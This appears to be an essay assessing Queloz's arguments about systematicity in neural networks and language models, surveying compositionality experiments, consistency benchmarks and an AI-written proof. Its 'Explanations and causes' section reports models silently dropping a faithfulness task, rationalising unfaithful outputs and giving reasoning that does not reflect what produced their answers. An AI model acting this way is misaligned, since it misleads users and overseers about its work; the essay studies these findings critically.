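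A connectionist could reply that practice explains systematicity. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may hone their ability to combine words through experience, which fits Queloz's view that the structure of thought comes from how people acquire conceptual abilities. But Lake and Baroni also say that nobody learns by working through a long series of related artificial grammars, and that they were modelling adult skills, not how people acquire them. Their participants took 23 minutes on average, so the explanation would have to be some other kind of practice earlier in life, which the experiment doesn't identify. Classicists may not be able to meet the strictest version of Fodor's demand either, as Aizawa argued and Queloz accepts.

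### Language models

Large language models easily handle sentences like "Mary loves John", and anyone who uses one can see that it can also handle sentences nobody has written before. To support his claim about their progress, Queloz quotes the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who wrote in 2024 that this progress called for a re-examination of old assumptions. That was a reason to revisit the challenge, but it did not settle whether networks had met it. In a later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner describe the findings as nuanced and still open to interpretation, and report that critics contest Lake and Baroni's claim.

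The question is hard to answer partly because language models train on so much text that researchers can rarely tell whether a model has combined familiar parts for the first time or remembered something similar. Researchers therefore often train smaller networks on restricted data. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at using known words in familiar grammatical structures but fail almost completely at structures absent from their training. These results may understate the networks' ability, because some of the failures came from quirks in the answer format, and scores improved significantly when researchers removed them.

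Invented words offer another way around the problem. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave their disc task to GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. It scored 58% at best, and 14% when they shuffled the examples. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues adapted Lake and Baroni's method to grid transformations. Their network, with only 5.7 million weights, did better on new combinations of transformations than GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This supports Lake and Baroni's view that specific practice helps. All these language models are now well out of date.

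Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, ran a test closer to the original examples. They taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, and then tested it in the passive, which is like going from "John loves Mary" to "Mary is loved by John". In one experiment, white things always blorked red things, which doesn't match the meaning of any known English verb. People's accuracy didn't reliably drop in the passive, but every model did worse. The models succeeded only when "blorked" could mean something like an existing verb, for instance when people blorked drinks.

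This is good evidence that a model can produce fluent sentences while its grammar remains tied to particular words and meanings. But the largest model Wilson and Frank tested had 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They also taught the models the verb by further training, whereas a chatbot user would explain a new word in the conversation. A larger model given such an explanation might do better.

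Language models also sometimes fail to combine facts they can state separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures this "compositionality gap", the share of cases in which a model gets each of two steps right but the combination wrong. For example, a model may correctly answer who wrote a book and when that author was born, but get the birth year wrong when the question names only the book. Researchers first reported the gap in GPT-3 in 2022, and it was still there in several newer models.

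In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argued that models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, even though they can now solve tasks beyond human ability. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short versions of various tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. On its own, the model often learned the short versions well but struggled with the long ones. It did better inside a harness, which is software that organises a model's work. In the most successful harness, the model wrote code that split a long text into pieces and sent the pieces to separate language model calls. This harness also helped when they trained the model on one subject and tested it on another that called for a similar strategy.

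Tasks like these test how well a system handles length and strategy more than whether it can swap John and Mary in a sentence. But they bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's dilemma, that a network either fails to account for systematicity or merely implements a symbolic system. In the harness, ordinary computer code joins the pieces together, and a classicist could say that the system succeeds because this code supplies the rule-governed symbols that the network lacks. A connectionist could answer that the network writes the code itself, much as a person uses pen and paper for long division, and that using pen and paper does not show that the person cannot combine numbers.

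Research on how transformers work internally raises the same issue. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models keep track of who has which property by adding a kind of tag to their internal vectors. If a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model can give Ann and Paris one tag and Bob and Rome another. It can then find Ann's city by matching the tags. Other researchers have worked out how a transformer trained on an artificial task combines functions with their arguments, and which components carry out each step.

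This is better evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn than a test score, because it concerns structure inside the network. The methods also resemble Smolensky's proposal to bind fillers to roles with vectors, except that these networks learned them in training. However, the findings come from particular tasks and do not establish that a model uses such methods whenever it needs them. They also leave open whether the networks have an alternative to a language of thought or have learned to implement one, which Millière and Buckner regard as a matter of debate.

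### What Queloz's argument loses

Queloz says that doing well on benchmarks is not enough to overcome the challenge, and he answers Fodor's theoretical arguments separately, using Evans and Brandom. His distinctions do not depend on the experiments. Even if every neural network failed every test, the structure of a single thought would still differ from the order among many thoughts.

Queloz's claim about where attention should go is more open to objection. After saying that the challenge has lost much of its force, he concludes that the time has "therefore" come to turn to what he calls the hard systematicity challenge, the task of building networks that strive for macrosystematicity. He later describes the empirical and theoretical hurdles for connectionism as cleared, which is too strong. Lake and Baroni's network fails seriously on cases close to its training, and language models have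 made recombining words look much easier without showing that it is reliable or explaining why it happens. Evans's and Brandom's arguments cannot settle these matters, because they concern whether systematicity requires mental symbols or atomic meanings, not whether any particular network is systematic.

Queloz could claim more modestly that people who rely on a model's answers have reason to want them to fit together, whether or not anyone has answered Fodor. That would justify working on the larger challenge alongside the old one, but not dropping the old one. The two may also be hard to separate in practice. A chatbot can notice that "every member may borrow ten books" conflicts with "members under twelve may borrow only five" only if it understands "member" and "borrow" the same way in both sentences. If its understanding of a word changes with the surrounding words or the order of the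 examples it has seen, it may contradict itself for that reason alone.

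## What more does Queloz ask of large language models, and do they deliver it?

A model that always understood "member" and "borrow" in the same way would avoid one source of contradiction, but it could still contradict itself. Anyone who can think that every member may borrow ten books can also think that some members may not, so the ability to recombine words is also an ability to form contradictory claims. Recombination tests are scored one sentence at a time, so a model could pass them by understanding every sentence perfectly and still tell one user that a medicine is safe with grapefruit juice and another that it is dangerous.

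Queloz's hard systematicity challenge is to build neural networks that strive for a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and unified by few principles. He thinks users who complain that AI is hard to explain are really missing this systematicity. A chatbot will explain almost any answer if asked, but the explanation is a problem when it conflicts with the facts or with another answer, or when every answer comes with a new principle.

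### Five reasons to make thoughts fit together

Queloz asks what people gain by systematising their own thoughts, and whether those gains carry over to AI. He identifies five functions.

The constitutive function is to make cognition possible. Someone who saw a stick as straight in the air and bent in the water, and was not bothered by the conflict, would not be treating these as two views of one stick. Likewise, if a chatbot asserts both a claim and its opposite and shows no tendency to resolve the conflict, it is hard to say that it believes either.

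The hermeneutic function is to help people understand a thought by showing what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. To understand the thought that something is a dog, for example, a person has to know that it isn't a bird. Scientists who get only a hypothesis from a neural network still need to see how it fits the data and the principles of their field, although the network itself doesn't need to understand anything.

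Systematising has an epistemological function because people decide whether to accept a new claim partly by checking whether it fits what they already accept. This check matters with AI because users rarely know how a model arrived at its answer. But a claim can fit and still be false, and Queloz grants that a scientific theory must also agree with observation.

The critical function concerns beliefs people already hold. Working out how these beliefs fit together can expose hidden conflicts, and people can use a chatbot to examine their own views in this way, or examine the chatbot's. This function is also why we expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show that their decisions follow from general principles. People affected by an AI-assisted decision have the same interest in knowing that similar cases are treated alike.

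The didactic function is to make a subject easier to teach and remember. Protestant theologians began publishing "systems" of doctrine in the sixteenth century because followers of the new faith were confused about what they were supposed to believe. A chatbot can do more than a textbook because the reader can keep asking how one point connects to another. Queloz adds that an orderly presentation is more persuasive, which is a problem when the content is wrong.

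Only the constitutive function bears on whether a model has thoughts of its own. The other four concern what people can do with a model's answers, so they would apply even if the model were only a very good text predictor.

### Striving without wanting

Queloz defines "strive" by behaviour, though the word suggests effort or desire. A model strives for systematicity if it reliably produces answers that fit together and also detects and corrects lapses, either by itself or in response to feedback. He compares this to grammar. A language model tends to write grammatical sentences and to correct the ones that aren't, and we can say so without supposing that it is conscious or wants anything.

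On this definition, counting contradictions tests only half of the challenge. Testing the other half requires showing the model its conflicting answers and seeing how it responds. That could still mislead, because a model that changes its answer after every objection will seem to repair contradictions, even when its original answer was right.

### How systematic does a model need to be?

Queloz thinks that how systematic a model needs to be depends on the model, the function it has to serve and the people it serves. He does not think every model should be as systematic as possible, and he remarks that philosophers soon discover at cocktail parties that too much systematising makes them boring.

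Suppose a hospital ethics committee uses a model for advice on who should receive a scarce treatment. Patients and their families will want to know that the committee applied the same principles to everyone. The critical function matters most here, so the advice has to be consistent and principled. Someone who asks a chatbot for entertaining facts about otters needs none of this, and Queloz thinks a source of trivia can come across as a mere pattern matcher without that being a problem. But if the person is writing quiz questions, the facts have to be right, so the epistemological function matters again.

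The dimensions of systematicity can conflict, and Queloz gives no general rule for balancing them, but the purpose a model is used for can sometimes settle the balance. A tutor may leave out exceptions to keep the rules few and memorable, but an adviser to the committee must include them. Queloz still gives no threshold for how much inconsistency a given use can tolerate. Since the same chatbot may both advise the committee and supply trivia, the standard often has to vary with the conversation instead of the model.

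### What training rewards

Language model training does not usually aim directly at systematicity. In the first stage, pre-training, the model only learns to predict the next word. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which assigned "dog" a probability of 59.49% and "horse" a probability of 0.72% after "the best type of pet is a". Pre-training penalises the model for bad predictions but not for contradictions, and the training text contains many contradictions. But a consistent continuation is often the most likely one, so the model may learn some consistency because it improves prediction.

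Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which they presumably choose partly for being coherent. They also use human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters tend to mark down answers that contradict themselves or the raters' own beliefs. Both methods therefore reward systematicity, but mainly within a single response, since a rater has no particular reason to know what the model told someone else.

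Writing in 2025, Queloz thought the results matched this account. A model could sound like a learned person in one conversation and contradict itself in the next. He compared language models to newspapers, which the Austrian satirist Karl Kraus described as indifferent to whether what they write today contradicts what they wrote yesterday. Models also did poorly when a text was longer than their context window, the amount they can take in at once. Some of this evidence was already old. The complaint he quotes about models meandering incoherently in long conversations was about models of GPT-3's generation, and he acknowledged that newer ones were much more systematic.

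### How consistent are newer models?

The easiest kind of consistency to measure is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning had not changed, and put all the versions to 13 models. They switched off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the change in wording. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers changed more than this suggests. In the worst cases, the answers to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and 47% of the sets of equivalent questions got conflicting marks.

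These marks are an imperfect measure of contradiction. Answers to factual questions were marked correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a conflict could mean only that the model declined to answer one version, while two different wrong answers counted as agreement. The models were also fairly old, the newest dating from 2025.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, tested models available in spring 2026. They took 270 questions that real users had asked about digital security and asked each model every question in ten separate runs. GPT-5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 92.2%. In one inconsistency, Claude answered in one run that HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers use, guarantees both encryption and the identity of the site's domain, and in another run that it guarantees only encryption.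 Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

The percentages are probably a little too high, because the ten answers to a question counted as consistent if they supported one another on average, even if some pairs contradicted each other. Consistency is also a poor guide to quality, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models, at 97.4%, but it gave good answers to only 47% of the questions.

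*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, also sometimes changed its answer to a repeated question depending on the preceding conversation. This generally happened more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic, where one would expect the answers to be most alike.

These results suggest that recent models contradict themselves less than Queloz's comparison with newspapers implies, at least when the question stays the same. But repeating a question is a narrow test, since a table of fixed answers would pass it. The test doesn't show whether advice about HTTPS fits advice about public wifi, or whether both follow from a few principles. A model also can't correct itself across separate runs, because it can't see its other answers.

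### One long argument

Models can do much better when they work on a single argument. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant of an n-by-n grid grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proofs show that this is not true of the permanent.

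According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n, however large k is. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a weaker but compatible bound.

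Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An invalid step or a gap would make the check fail, so AI can now keep a long and very difficult argument consistent throughout. This is easier in mathematics than in conversation. A formal proof states all its premises, and a checker can report exactly where it fails, which is the kind of outside feedback that Queloz's definition of striving allows. Nobody runs such a checker over everything a chatbot tells its users, so a model that can prove VP ≠ VNP might still give two of them different accounts of HTTPS.

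### Explanations and causes

A model can also give a coherent explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source text. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which discussed the document's structure instead. Claude Sonnet more often argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful output; this pattern made up 65.1% of its reasoning. Claude at least disclosed a reason, but a reader who had not seen the original instruction could easily mistake this for responsible behaviour and not notice that the model had dropped the task.

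Contradictions can help expose such cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for logical inconsistencies in the answers of leading models. A model might say yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. If it gives plausible reasoning both times, something other than the reasoning is probably deciding the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

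Queloz distinguishes explaining a model, by describing the mechanisms that produced an output, from explaining the output, by giving reasons to accept it. His argument concerns outputs. This distinction answers the difficulty well for most of his five functions. The Lean proof is an excellent reason to believe VP ≠ VNP, however the model found it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses a test in which researchers replace a model's reasoning with a misleading version. If the model ignores the replacement and answers correctly, its answer does not follow from the written reasoning, but most users would still prefer the correct answer.

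The distinction helps less with fairness. Queloz wants people to be able to verify that a decision rests on the right considerations, which means verifying what produced it. A biased model could give a principled rationale for every refusal, even if bias produced it.

Comparing decisions across cases would catch some biases without relying on the model's explanations. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used ten moral scenarios, each in three versions with different demographic details. GPT-5.5's verdict varied between versions in two scenarios, and in one when it reasoned before answering. Queloz's critical function calls for this kind of check, but such checks can find only the biases that somebody thinks to look for. Queloz claims that the demand for explainability is just one part of the demand for systematicity. That seems too strong for fairness, because people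 also need evidence about how the model reached its decision.

Such evidence is hard to get. *Would this change your answer?* found that, for one small open model, interpretability tools added nothing to what the transcript already provided for assessing explanations of the model's behaviour. The mechanisms may also be messy. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on the inner workings of language models and find that several mechanisms of varying quality, which they call "parallel mechanisms", often work on the same task at once. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that worked out the final digits. Cruder mechanisms can also outweigh better ones. Researchers found a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but the model containing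 it was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible.

An explanation that cites a single principle may therefore describe only part of what produced an answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models do not strive for parsimony as humans do. They think this weakens the case for trusting the models, because success on a task does not show whether a model relied on a few good principles or many shortcuts. Their standard is stricter than the behavioural definition of striving. A model with untidy mechanisms could still meet that definition if its answers fitted together and it corrected those that didn't.

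### When values conflict

Truths about geography are connected, so if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz suggests that a model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and correct errors. A detective can catch colluding witnesses in a similar way, because their story will probably conflict sooner or later with a fact the detective has established. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has expressed optimism about AI on similar grounds, saying that true things form a connected web that lies don't fit into.

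Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams doubt that ethics works this way. They hold that several basic values exist, that these can conflict, and that no common scale settles the conflicts. Honesty may require telling a friend a painful truth, while kindness requires keeping quiet. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but pluralists think two conflicting beliefs about what one ought to do may both be right. Whoever acts on one then has reason to regret sacrificing the other value. If so, training a model to eliminate such conflicts would give it a distorted picture of ethics. Utilitarians and many Kantians think the conflicts are only apparent, so this limit on systematicity applies only if the pluralists are right.

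The hospital ethics committee has a strong need for systematic advice, but if values are plural, the truth about its subject may not be systematic. The two are easier to reconcile than they seem. Honesty can count in favour of telling a patient something while kindness counts against it, without any contradiction. Pluralism mainly casts doubt on whether every decision can be derived from a few principles. The committee can still state which values conflict, explain which it considered more important, and treat similar cases similarly.

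A model can help with part of this. Queloz describes a system called Kaleido, which generates a hundred considerations that might bear on a situation, discards the irrelevant ones, and labels each of the rest as supporting or opposing the action. He argues that the person who has to act must still judge which consideration matters most.

Pluralism does not justify a verdict that changes with the wording of the question. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five families of models gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the verdicts that did change did so even though the values at stake were the same.
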